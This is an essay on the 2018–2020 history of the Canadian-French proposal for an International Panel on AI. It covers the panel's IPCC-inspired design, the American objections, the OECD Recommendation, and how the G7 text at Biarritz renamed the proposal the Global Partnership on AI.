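# US Resistance and the 2019 Change from International Panel on AI to Global Partnership on AI

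## The panel that Canada and France proposed

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body through which governments and outside experts work together on AI policy. It grew out of plans that Canada and France announced in December 2018 for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), which some accounts describe as a different kind of body. French leaders compared the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The United States was the only G7 country that declined to back the proposal. The initiative had become the GPAI by the G7 summit at Biarritz in August 2019. The United States joined in May 2020, and fifteen founding members launched the partnership on 15 June 2020.

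People often say that American resistance caused the change from panel to partnership, and that the change left the body with a narrower mandate and less interest in assessing science. The obvious baseline for judging both claims is the texts that Canada and France published before the Biarritz summit, which differ in places from what French politicians said about them.

### The G7, the OECD and the climate panel

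The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The country that holds the yearly presidency sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and steers the drafting of joint texts. Canada held the presidency in 2018, France in 2019 and the United States in 2020. The panel's two sponsors therefore had two consecutive years to present it to the other members. Joint texts need every member's agreement, so a single member can keep a proposal out of them, but it cannot stop the others from going ahead on their own.

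The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based in Paris, is larger and more technical. In 2019 it had 36 member countries, including the United States. Its permanent staff collect statistics, compare national policies and prepare standards, most of which are not legally binding. In May 2019 its members adopted a non-binding standard on AI. Any new AI panel would have to define its role alongside an organisation that already did some of the same work.

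The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own, and its rule is to inform policy without prescribing it. Its 195 member governments meet in plenary to decide which reports they want and agree on an outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the scientists who lead the panel choose authors from among them. The authors, who are unpaid, read the published research and report what it supports and with how much confidence. Other experts comment on the drafts, and so do governments. Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors in the room, until nobody objects to the wording. The main reports come out every four to six years and, according to *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019), compile systematic reviews of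 the literature, including the open questions and bottlenecks.

Line-by-line approval gives the IPCC's findings much of their authority, since a government cannot easily disown a summary that its own delegates accepted. It also lets governments influence what the summary says. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of a similar structure for AI, but noted that the need for consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk. An AI panel that copied the IPCC would have had the same weakness.

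### From study group to panel

Canada and France put the proposal in writing on 7 June 2018, the day before the G7 leaders met at Charlevoix in Quebec. In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Navdeep Bains, the Canadian innovation minister, and Frédérique Vidal, the French research minister, called for an "international study group". It would include government experts and recognised specialists from science, industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent structure. The ministers wrote that the group "must be able to work independently" to analyse "the scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" needed to understand AI and the consequences of its use.

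The drafters very probably borrowed that last phrase from the IPCC, whose governing principles define its role as assessing "the scientific, technical and socio-economic information" relevant to the risk of climate change. They seem to have had the IPCC in mind from the beginning, although the statement does not name it. Canada and France also promised a task force, which would recommend the group's scope and governance by the end of the year and share its results within the G7.

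The open comparison with the IPCC came from the French side. Nicolas Miailhe (2018), a co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, described the panel as "modelled on the IPCC" in *AI & Global Governance*, two weeks after the December announcement. He traced the panel to President Emmanuel Macron's launch of the French AI strategy in March 2018. Macron himself had made the comparison by 12 November 2018, when he spoke at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that France was hosting. In the *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron* (2018), he promised to use the French G7 presidency to lead the creation of "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC" for AI.

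Macron went on to describe something looser than the original. He wanted a "large scope", with civil society and innovators working alongside top scientists. The OECD would provide support on innovation, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, would do so on ethics. He argued that there could be no genuine IPCC for AI without ethical reflection. He had spent most of the speech calling for more regulation of the internet and for a path between what he called its Californian and Chinese forms. Macron gave the panel no regulatory power, but a listener could easily have taken it for part of that programme.

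French officials liked the label and kept using it. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, the French research ministry, listed a "GIEC de l'IA" among the aims of the national AI effort (GIEC is the French acronym for the IPCC) and described it as independent world expertise that would inform democratic debate and watch over ethics. On 26 September 2019, a month after Biarritz, Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the French AI strategy, told a parliamentary committee that the Biarritz agreement would create this "GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle", which by then had its new name (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019). Because French officials used the label both before and after the change, it is weak evidence of what either version of the body was meant to do.

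The texts that Canada published do not compare the proposed panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and only the names recall it. "International Panel" resembles "Intergovernmental Panel", and the French name, *groupe international d'experts sur l'intelligence artificielle*, is even closer to *groupe d'experts intergouvernemental*, the start of the IPCC's French name (GIEC). The French name for the AI panel appears in the Direction générale des Entreprises' *Le Canada et la France œuvrent aux côtés de la communauté internationale* (2019).

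### The mandate of December 2018

Canada and France announced the panel's mandate in Montreal on 6 December 2018, at a one-day G7 conference on AI. About 150 people attended, all selected by G7 partners, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* reported that the other members were still undecided, but that Mounir Mahjoubi, then the French secretary of state for digital affairs, expected both G7 and EU countries to join.

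Under the mandate, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel's mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". It would conduct analysis to guide policy, and to that end "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members". It would set up working groups, partly to share information. It would also follow what the G7, the G20, the OECD, the United Nations and individual countries were doing on AI, look for gaps and "maximise coordination". Its coverage was to be global and comprehensive, and the mandate named six perspectives: progress in science and technology, changes in the economy, human rights, society as a whole, geopolitics, and the diversity of cultures.

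Eight illustrative themes followed, including data access, privacy, the future of work, and equity and the public good. AI safety was not a separate theme, though "Trust in AI" may have been meant to cover it.

In their June statement, the ministers wanted a group that would work independently to understand AI and its consequences. The December mandate no longer required independence, and it stated the panel's purpose as responsible adoption, with analysis as a means to it. It also gave about as much space to coordinating and convening as to reports, though the June statement had already mentioned both activities.

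### The drafts of May 2019

In Paris on 16 May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers, Bains and Cédric O, Mahjoubi's successor, released a draft declaration and an outline of the panel's organisation. *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (Government of Canada, 2019) lists expressions of interest from Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union. The United States was the only other G7 member not on the list. Canada and France planned to launch the panel formally at Biarritz that summer and to hold a forum of experts in Paris in October to suggest priorities for its work.

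The draft declaration mainly set out what countries had to accept to take part. Under the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, participants would commit to ten shared values, including in their own development and use of AI. Few governments would have objected to innovation and growth, diversity and inclusion, the UN's sustainable development goals, or the closing of digital divides. Other values were more demanding, requiring participants to encourage investment in open datasets and open-source software "wherever possible", and to protect democratic institutions, the rule of law, the free market and the freedom of the press. International scientific collaboration was listed tenth. The draft acknowledged that the values might conflict and let each participant set priorities. It contained no procedure for dealing with a participant that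 failed to uphold them, but required a review of both the declaration and the governance structure within three years of the launch.

*International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page draft "for discussion" from the Direction générale des Entreprises, the business directorate of the French economy ministry, describes how the panel would work. A high-level meeting would give strategic direction once a year. A steering committee of representatives from states, industry, science and civil society would meet two or three times a year and oversee the panel together with the participating countries. Working groups would cover subjects such as governance, innovation and development, and a secretariat would handle administration. A "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary" would carry out the work plan and meet once a year to produce a report. The panel would also "showcase key achievements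 in AI", which fits poorly with its role of weighing evidence.

Participating countries were to "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions" of the panel. The French version, the Direction générale des Entreprises' *Groupe international d’experts en intelligence artificielle*, uses *prendre en compte et à soutenir* ("to take into account and to support"). Both go further than a promise to read the report, though neither would bind a government to any particular measure.

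Small signs suggest that the sponsors had slightly different ideas of the panel. In the Canadian release of 16 May, O calls for "an international platform". In the English version from the Direction générale des Entreprises, the same sentence has "an international expertise" instead. This may be only a translator's choice, but it fits the rest of the record, in which the French government spoke of expertise and the climate panel, while the texts issued in Ottawa emphasized collaboration and responsible use.

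### The design beside the IPCC's

| Feature | IPCC | IPAI, in the texts of December 2018 and May 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | 195 governments, under two UN bodies | Participants that accept ten shared values; no parent organisation |
| Direction | Governments in plenary | Yearly high-level meeting; steering committee of states, industry, scientists and civil society |
| Who orders reports | Governments | Members |
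| Material | Published research | "Multidisciplinary research results", with no rules of evidence |
| Rhythm | A full assessment every four to six years | An expert plenary and a report every year |
| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary | No procedure |
| Commitment to act on findings | None | To "consider and advance" them |
| Other tasks | Methods for national emissions inventories | Coordinating AI initiatives, sharing best practices, showcasing achievements |

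The proposed panel most closely resembles the IPCC in who commissions its work. The panel would work "at the request of its members", and the IPCC also writes reports that governments commission, yet it is still regarded as a scientific body. Like the IPCC, the panel would also rely on outside experts and divide its work among working groups.

The Canadian and French texts do not commit the panel to the methods that give IPCC reports their authority. IPCC authors cover the literature systematically, answer reviewers and state their confidence in each main finding. The texts do not specify how the panel would choose authors, what would count as evidence or who would review a draft. A plenary that meets once a year "to produce report" sounds more like a conference with proceedings than like several years of assessment. In December 2018, Miailhe had noted that critics faulted the IPCC for imprecision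 about uncertainty, and he wanted closer scrutiny of the "grey literature", meaning work outside peer-reviewed journals, which in AI ranged from reports by national academies to fear-mongering. The drafts published in May 2019 address neither point. They were short outlines, and detailed procedures could have followed, since the declaration refers to separate terms of reference.

Governments would also have had a different role than in the IPCC, where they approve a report's wording and then have no further obligations to it. Under the IPAI drafts, they would have promised in advance to carry the conclusions forward, without line-by-line approval of the text. On paper, that leaves the experts freer and asks more of the governments. It is doubtful that any government would have promised to advance conclusions whose text it had not approved, and the drafters may have counted on the steering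 committee to prevent problems.

Industry would have had seats on that committee, which raises a difficulty that the IPCC does not have in the same form. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of their systems conservatively, and here some of them could have helped oversee the assessor. In August 2019, before Biarritz, the *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) had already urged governments to support the group and shield it from undue influence. The editors took it for a committee that would advise on the ethics of AI, which is quite different from a climate-style review of research.

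The IPCC's original role did extend to policy, though. The UN's 1988 brief, which *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) quotes, asked for recommendations as well as a review of the science, and even for elements of a "possible future international convention on climate". An AI panel meant to guide policy would therefore not have been so different from the early IPCC. The declaration of values is harder to reconcile with the IPCC model. The IPCC includes governments of every kind, which is one reason they all take its summaries seriously. A panel whose participants pledged to support press freedom and the free market would probably not have included China, one of the two countries doing the most AI research.

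The panel therefore resembled the IPCC in its general idea, a standing body of experts that reports to governments on commission, but in little of its procedure. The resemblance was also weakening before Biarritz. The demand for independent work, made in June 2018, was missing in December. The word "assessments", used in December, was missing from the declaration and the organisational page of May 2019, which say only that the panel adopts "reports". Private American pressure could have contributed to these changes, since the United States took part in the G7's work on AI throughout, and sponsors sometimes soften a text in advance to win over a reluctant partner. But the drafts were Canadian and French, and they contain no sign of American influence. Much of what distinguishes the proposed panel from the IPCC, including the wide scope and the seats for innovators and civil society, was already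 in Macron's speech of November 2018.

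## The American objections and the replies to them

The G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 15 May 2019, the day before Canada and France released their draft declaration. France, as host, also invited Australia, Chile, India, New Zealand, the OECD, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. The three topics were AI, harmful content online, and trust in digital infrastructure such as 5G.

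According to the G7's *Chair's Summary*, all the other G7 members except the United States expressed interest in the panel, as did the European Union, India and New Zealand. Australia and Chile also attended but are not on the list, so absence from it does not prove that a government objected. The ministers settled nothing, and France planned to continue the discussion until the Biarritz summit in the sherpa track, the negotiations in which leaders' personal representatives prepare a summit and its texts.

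The chair's summary, which is the host's own account of the meeting, records no disagreement about the panel. According to the summary, participants "welcomed" the OECD Recommendation on AI, which the OECD adopted a week later, and "discussed" the panel, its objectives and the means of achieving them. The French probably could not claim more than discussion of the panel while one member remained unconvinced.

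### A thin public record

The fullest account of the American objections appeared almost eight months later in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020), which WIRED published on 6 January 2020. It reports three objections: the new body would be needless bureaucracy, it could be too heavy-handed, and it would duplicate the OECD. By then the initiative had been called the Global Partnership on AI for more than four months, so the American officials were criticising the renamed body. Their remarks are only indirect evidence of what American negotiators had wanted before Biarritz.

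The record from 2019 itself is thin. On 24 May 2019 Lynne Parker, then assistant director for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke at a symposium in Washington on whether AI would benefit from more international cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the National Academies' proceedings of the symposium, reports that she described the administration's part in developing the OECD principles and the OECD's plan for an AI policy observatory. It records no comment from her on the panel, although the panel was clearly relevant to the topic. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, did not mention the panel either when he spoke at the OECD in Paris three days earlier, although he was in the city for the G7 meetings.

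In July, an unnamed State Department official came closer to objecting publicly. *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development* (Science|Business, 2019) quotes the official calling the OECD "our preferred venue" for further work on AI and saying of a possible international treaty, "We don't see any need for that." The article then describes the Canadian and French wish for a body like the UN climate panel, but the official was rejecting a treaty, which the Canadian and French drafts did not propose. Before Biarritz, then, American officials said publicly what they favored, and their objections to the panel mostly have to be inferred.

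### Needless bureaucracy

Simonite attributes the complaint about bureaucracy to the White House, without naming or quoting an official. The complaint has some basis in the organisational draft that the Government of Canada published, which provides for five kinds of organ, from a yearly high-level meeting down to working groups. That is a lot of structure for a body whose main product was a report.

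However, three of the five would have met no more than three times a year, and the secretariat's tasks were mainly administrative. The draft gives no budget or number of staff, so nobody could have known in May 2019 how large the apparatus would become. Whether it was needless depended mostly on whether another organisation was already doing the work, so this complaint overlaps with the one about duplication. Neither the French nor the Canadian officials in Simonite's article answer this complaint separately.

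### Heavy-handedness

Parker, by then deputy chief technology officer of the United States, raised the second objection when she told Simonite, "Our concerns are that the group could be too heavy-handed." She added that it would be "unethical to hamper and squash down the development" of AI until people no longer wanted to use it.

Kratsios had made a general version of this argument in his Paris speech, which LittleSis, an online database of influential people, reproduces. He warned that "a rush to impose onerous and duplicative regulations" would hand America's competitive edge to authoritarian governments. He argued that policy should respond to clear evidence of harm, and that governments could gather that evidence only by letting innovation go ahead first.

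In December 2019, Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs, spoke in Washington to Kratsios, by then the US chief technology officer, about the partnership's future. In an interview afterwards, O told Simonite that "there is a common consensus but for one country". He expressed sympathy with the worry that the project might slow American technology companies, but pointed to China, which was using facial recognition to strengthen its security apparatus. He said that to keep western countries from using AI to control their populations in the same way, "you need to set up some rules that must be common".

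Both men appealed to the danger from authoritarian states. Kratsios feared that rules would make democracies lose a technological race, while O feared that democracies without common rules would adopt Chinese practices. These fears are compatible, since a government could forbid the use of AI to control citizens and leave most commercial development alone. But O's argument was an awkward reply to Parker, because she worried that the body would lead to restrictions and he defended it by saying that the world needed common rules.

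Simonite notes that the body's advice would not be legally binding and that it would have no means of regulating private companies. He also doubts how far it could constrain national AI programmes. The May drafts support him, since they give the panel no power to make rules, inspect anyone or impose penalties. The charge of heavy-handedness therefore does not fit the drafts as a claim about legal powers.

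The American objection makes more sense as a worry about political pressure. Participating countries would have promised to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions and, under the declaration released by the Government of Canada, to apply ten shared values to their own development and use of AI. A government that ignored a critical report could have expected others to remind it of those promises. Kratsios evidently cared about the difference between advising and making policy. When the United States joined in May 2020, he said his team had "worked very hard to make clear" that the partnership would not set standards or make policy, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*.

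Industry seems to have been less worried. On 22 August 2019, two days before the Biarritz summit opened, leading industry associations from G7 countries published joint recommendations in DIGITALEUROPE's *G7 Summit in Biarritz* (2019). The associations were wary of hasty regulation and argued that existing law already protected citizens adequately in the vast majority of cases. Yet they expected the panel to "encourage global collaboration on innovation, research and investment". This is one sentence in a text addressed to the summit's leaders and may partly be courtesy, but it does not suggest that the associations expected the panel to slow them down.

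### Duplication of the OECD

Parker's other objection was that the partnership seemed likely to repeat work the OECD was already doing. She said the OECD had a network of experts to advise its members on AI policy and had produced principles that were not too restrictive and that more than 40 countries endorsed.

The drafts support this objection better than the other two. The OECD worked on most of the subjects the panel was to cover, and its observatory would gather knowledge about AI and compare national policies, much as the panel was to follow AI initiatives around the world. Canada and France had foreseen the problem, since the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada promised cooperation with "related international organizations". But neither the mandate nor the drafts of May 2019 explain how the panel and the OECD would divide the work.

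The panel's overlap with the OECD was only partial. India, which had expressed interest in the panel, was not an OECD member. The panel was also supposed to become a reference point for research results from many disciplines, which is a different task from collecting and comparing policies. An American official could have replied that the OECD could fill this role too. In his Paris speech, Kratsios praised its "fact finding analytical research capabilities" and its practice of bringing different groups together, and he wanted more research on difficult issues before anyone suggested regulation.

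The American preference for the OECD is relevant to the claim that American resistance made the initiative less scientific. In their recorded objections, American officials complained about bureaucracy, restriction and overlap, but did not object to an international body assessing research. They wanted this work done in an organisation they already knew and belonged to. Their resistance could still have weakened the scientific side of the proposal if its sponsors gave up tasks to avoid competing with the OECD, but only as a side effect.

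Canada and France responded to the charge of duplication by changing their plan. By January 2020, they told Simonite, the plan was for the OECD to support part of the partnership, and for the partnership's work to complement the OECD's own AI programmes. American pressure may well have encouraged this change, but it was not a complete reversal, because President Macron had already said in November 2018 that the OECD would support the body he had in mind.

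The sponsors were also prepared to go ahead without the Americans. Hans Parmar, a spokesman for the Canadian innovation department, told Simonite that the other six G7 members and several more countries were meeting every two weeks and aimed to launch the partnership in "early 2020".

### The OECD Recommendation of 22 May 2019

The alternative that American officials kept praising was a text of four pages. The OECD's 36 members adopted the Recommendation on AI in Paris on 22 May 2019, and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania joined them, which made 42 countries in all. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society had helped to prepare it. CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* summarises its five principles as follows:

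- AI should benefit people and the planet through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- AI systems should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, with safeguards such as human intervention where necessary.
- People should be able to understand when they are dealing with an AI system and to challenge its results.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifetimes, and the risks should be under continual assessment.
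- Those who develop, deploy or operate AI should be accountable for its proper functioning.

The five recommendations to governments are to promote investment in research, build digital infrastructure and ways of sharing data, create a policy environment that "will open the way to deployment" of trustworthy systems, train workers and support them through the transition, and cooperate across borders on information and standards. None of this is legally binding, but non-binding OECD texts can have a good deal of influence. The OECD pointed out that its privacy guidelines underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

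The Recommendation's content suited the administration. Kratsios stressed that it called for "flexible, light touch policy environments" and covered many of the same issues as the American AI Initiative, which Trump had launched by executive order in February 2019. Delcker (2019), in *US to endorse new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, noted that the text leaves open whether AI needs binding rules. Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division, told him that it was "completely premature to know whether and what to regulate". Even the principle of accountability could be read mildly. Some participants in the drafting told Science|Business that it could apply to companies that released faulty AI software, while others replied that the drafters would then have written "liable". Fortune (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff", though it thought American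 participation better than abstention.

American officials had also helped to write the text. Lohr (2019), in *A.I. and Privacy Concerns Get White House to Embrace Global Cooperation*, reported that the administration began to work closely with the OECD on AI guidelines in September 2018, three months after the first Canadian and French statement and three months before the two countries announced the panel's mandate. The American preference for the OECD therefore probably did not begin as a manoeuvre against the panel. Delcker reports that US officials had instead stepped up their cooperation because they were alarmed that the European Union's new privacy rules might become a global standard.

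American officials also liked the OECD as a venue. Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, wrote for the US Commerce Department that many groups were working on AI policy but that the OECD was "unique" because its members shared democratic values and a commitment to innovation. Alexander added that the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda" there. The State Department official quoted in July valued the OECD as an economic organisation rather than a security agency. At the end of June the G20 leaders, including Trump, had endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, so American officials could argue that a framework reaching well beyond the OECD's membership already existed.

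It is hard to believe that the administration objected to the panel's values as such, because the OECD Recommendation and the panel's draft declaration both include human rights, democratic values, inclusion, transparency and accountability. It cannot have objected to every kind of political commitment either. Carblanc said that countries that adopted the principles expressed a "political commitment" to carry them out, and that her group would monitor how they did so.

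The greater difference was that American officials accepted a finished OECD text whose wording they had negotiated, while the panel's participants would have committed themselves to conclusions not yet written. A cautious government could reasonably accept the OECD text and refuse the panel, even though neither commitment was legally binding. This is the best argument for Parker's objection, although she is not on record as making it.

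### The same arguments in 2025 and 2026

American officials repeated two of the three arguments in 2025 and 2026, in broader terms. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that 61 countries supported. Vice-President JD Vance warned there that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Computer Weekly, *AI Action Summit*), though he also called for international regimes that would foster the technology. A year later Kratsios, once again a White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and spoke against "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In June 2026, before another French-hosted G7 summit, *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies'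 Widening Rift Over AI* (Scott, 2026) reported that the United States opposed multilateral agreements that might undermine its industrial advantage. The duplication argument and the OECD are less prominent in these statements. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, with a report from a new scientific panel, the United States took part only at working level. That summer it preferred its own text, a joint statement on a "pro-growth approach to AI" that 34 other nations signed (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

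## The Biarritz summit and the change of name

In May, the Government of Canada announced the launch of its panel with France, but the two countries did not launch it at Biarritz. By the end of the summit on 26 August, the leaders had issued a digital policy text that used a new name, Global Partnership on AI.

At Charlevoix in 2018, President Trump withdrew his support for the communiqué hours after the leaders agreed on it. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that President Macron wanted to avoid a repeat at Biarritz, and that the leaders wrote the main declaration themselves, on a single page. The AI initiative appears in a separate document, the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), which the G7 issued with Australia, Chile, India and South Africa. Most of its eight paragraphs concern free expression, foreign interference, terrorist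 content, data flows and 5G. The last two cover AI, and one sentence is about the partnership.

### What the leaders acknowledged

In paragraph 8 of the G7 text, the leaders "acknowledge" the partnership, attribute the proposal to Canada and France, and mention "other related initiatives" alongside it. A government that acknowledges an initiative records that it knows of it, without necessarily approving of it or promising to join, fund it or follow its advice. If the leaders had used "endorse", they would have expressed approval, and if they had used "launch", they would have created the body and made it awkward for any of them to stay outside. G7 texts are not legally binding, so the difference is only political, but Washington had not agreed to join and could accept "acknowledge", the weakest of the three verbs, without changing its position.

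The G7's French version has *prenons note* ("we take note"), which is plainer. Taking note is not hostile in itself, since in the same strategy the leaders also take note of the work of the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, their own arrangement against foreign interference in democracies. But they used warmer language elsewhere. They "welcome" the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI, and they "agree on the need" to address security weaknesses in 5G networks. They were cooler about an international partnership for information and democracy, saying only that they "were informed" of its progress.

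In the rest of the sentence, the leaders also kept some distance from the proposal. They attributed it to its two sponsors, Canada and France, and by adding "other related initiatives" they gave it no special standing.

In paragraph 8, the leaders commit only to "continue to explore ways" of advancing their work on AI. Byrd (2020), in *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, prepared with the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, treated this as the commitment and gave every member full marks, including the United States. A government earned full marks by acting on at least three of four points, such as exploring ways to share research results or best practices. Joining the partnership was not one of the four. The assessment also ran until November 2020, by which time the United States had joined, so the score does not show what American policy was in the autumn of 2019.

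Later accounts often describe the outcome in stronger terms. Byrd writes that Trudeau and Macron "established" the partnership on 26 August, but cites a release from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada in which Trudeau only "advanced" it. Andrew Wyckoff, who then directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation, wrote in slides for a Vienna conference that the summit "adopted" it (Wyckoff (2023)). The KDD Lab, an Italian research group, uses "decided". The OECD's June 2020 release, reprinted in Explore AI Ethics (2020), comes closest to the text with "officially proposed".

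### Paragraph 8 beside the panel's mandate

Much of the paragraph's wording comes from the Canadian and French documents. The mandate below is the one the Canadian Prime Minister's office published.

| Element | IPAI mandate, December 2018 | Biarritz Strategy, August 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | "Support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" | Leaders acknowledge the need to "support and guide the responsible development of AI" |
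| Values | Human-centric AI; human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation, economic growth | The same list, without "human-centric" |
| Research results and best practices | The panel as a "global point of reference" for understanding and sharing them | Leaders explore ways to understand and share them "on a regular basis" |
| International AI initiatives | The panel convenes them | Leaders explore ways of "bringing together" such initiatives |
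| Analysis to guide policy | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Reports and assessments | At the members' request | Not mentioned |
| Working groups | Yes, or similar mechanisms | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring others' work and finding gaps | Yes | Not mentioned |
| OECD | One of several bodies whose work the panel would draw on | Leaders welcome its support, in line with its Recommendation on AI |

Some of the changes predate the summit. The draft declaration that the Government of Canada published in May added the word "multidisciplinary" to the phrase about research results. The news release of the same day replaced "adoption" with "development" and dropped "human-centric" in its statement of the panel's purpose. The leaders used that statement almost word for word. Trump therefore accepted a description of the purpose that Canada and France had written, which fits the impression from the OECD negotiations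 that his administration objected little to the values.

More importantly, the leaders at Biarritz described the work as their own rather than the panel's. The mandate had assigned the panel to share research results and convene initiatives. At Biarritz, the leaders said they would explore ways to advance "our work on AI" for those purposes, and only then acknowledged the partnership "in that regard". They gave the partnership no task of its own and did not mention its organs, its members' obligations or its products.

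Paragraph 8 of the strategy shows that the G7 as a whole had not asked for a body to assess AI research, but not that the leaders removed scientific assessment from the mandate. The strategy is not a mandate, and paragraph 8 also does not mention working groups, which Canada and France kept in their plans. The sponsors had already dropped the word "assessments" from their own drafts in May. Whether the partnership would assess research anyway was still up to its sponsors and whoever joined them.

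### Montreal and Paris in the autumn

Canada and France went ahead with the partnership. On 6 September 2019 the Canadian and Quebec governments announced an international centre of expertise in Montreal to support its work. According to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019), the federal government would pay up to CAD 10 million over five years once the centre opened. Quebec's contribution was CAD 5 million that it had already granted to Montréal International, the city's investment agency, to create or attract an international AI organisation.

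The centre would also have national duties, analysing measures to strengthen Canada's ability to commercialise and adopt AI and assisting the federal government's advisory council on AI. Quebec was to have a special role in Canada's delegation to the partnership. The project was partly industrial policy for the two governments, and they had good reason to continue with it regardless of the US position.

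The release is also the clearest evidence that the sponsors regarded the panel and the partnership as one project. The department wrote that the partnership had previously been called the *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, and gave no reason for the change. It also reused a sentence from May that called the panel's creation a key element of the 2018 Canada-France statement, replacing the panel's name with the partnership's. The change is more noticeable in French than in English because *Partenariat mondial* drops the word "experts".

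France held its Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris from 28 to 30 October. Malik Ghallab, a roboticist who helped to organise it, said in CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* that it drew almost 450 participants from 24 countries, most of them academics. PNRIA (2019), a French AI research newsletter, put attendance at about 400. Ghallab called the forum a launch pad for the partnership, whose working groups would take the forum's recommendations as their first agenda. The partnership's future members were to meet during the event.

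Macron closed the forum on 30 October. According to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, he announced that the OECD would host the secretariat and that two centres of expertise would support the partnership, the one in Montreal and another in Paris under Inria, the French national institute for computer science. In the organisational draft that the Government of Canada published in May, the secretariat was to be "independent", and its jobs included managing relations with multilateral partners. Placing it at the OECD, one of those partners, is the most substantial change to the design in 2019 for which there is good evidence.

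Most of the other parts stayed. Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) describes a steering committee, a plenary of experts, four working groups (on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation) and a ruling council that included ministers. The council resembles the yearly high-level meeting in the May draft, and the other organs kept their names. Macron said in his speech that the aim was "to foster debate and hopefully reach a consensus on key issues". The IPCC also seeks consensus, but Macron was describing a forum of researchers, companies and governments, and the article does not mention reviews of published research.

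The panel's ideas also remained after the name changed. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summarised the forum's aims in terms close to those of the panel's draft declaration, including the references to the free market and freedom of the press. Ghallab confirmed that the IPCC had inspired the partnership, though he expected it to work differently.

### Why the panel became a partnership

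The new name became public at the summit or shortly before it. The *Nature* editorial of August 2019 still referred to a panel. Canada and France must therefore have settled on the change between mid-May and 26 August. During that period, the sherpas were negotiating the summit's texts, and the United States was the only G7 member that had not expressed interest. This timing is the main reason to think American resistance caused the change, but other things happened in the same three months, including the OECD's adoption of its Recommendation. Simonite reported the renaming in January 2020 without explaining it.

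Wyckoff is the one person close to the events who has named a cause. He writes in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) that the Trump administration "did not want any association with the IPCC and climate change". As the OECD director responsible for AI, he was well placed to know. The motive is believable because Trump had announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, and French leaders had been promoting an IPCC for AI.

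His chronology is wrong. He writes that American membership led to the change of name, but the United States joined in May 2020, nine months after the new name appeared. He also dates the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 a year too early. His account is still some evidence of motive, because an official can misremember the order of events after five years but correctly remember what the Americans disliked. But Lynne Parker, the White House official who criticised the partnership on the record, did not mention the climate panel. The coordinator of the French AI strategy also repeated the comparison with that panel in parliament a month after the summit, which would not have helped if Paris had changed the name to spare Washington the comparison.

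The dates would better fit a different concession, one made to get the initiative mentioned in the Biarritz Strategy. A joint text needs every member's agreement, so Canada and France could not include their initiative without American consent. In exchange for that one sentence, they may have accepted a more neutral name, the verb "acknowledge" and the friendly words about the OECD, and left American membership for later. That would explain how Trump could accept paragraph 8 while his officials went on opposing the body. This is an inference, which only the sherpas' drafts or a negotiator's testimony could confirm. If the sponsors hoped that the name would bring the United States in, they were disappointed. In January 2020 it was still the only G7 member holding out, and a new name could not resolve its objections.

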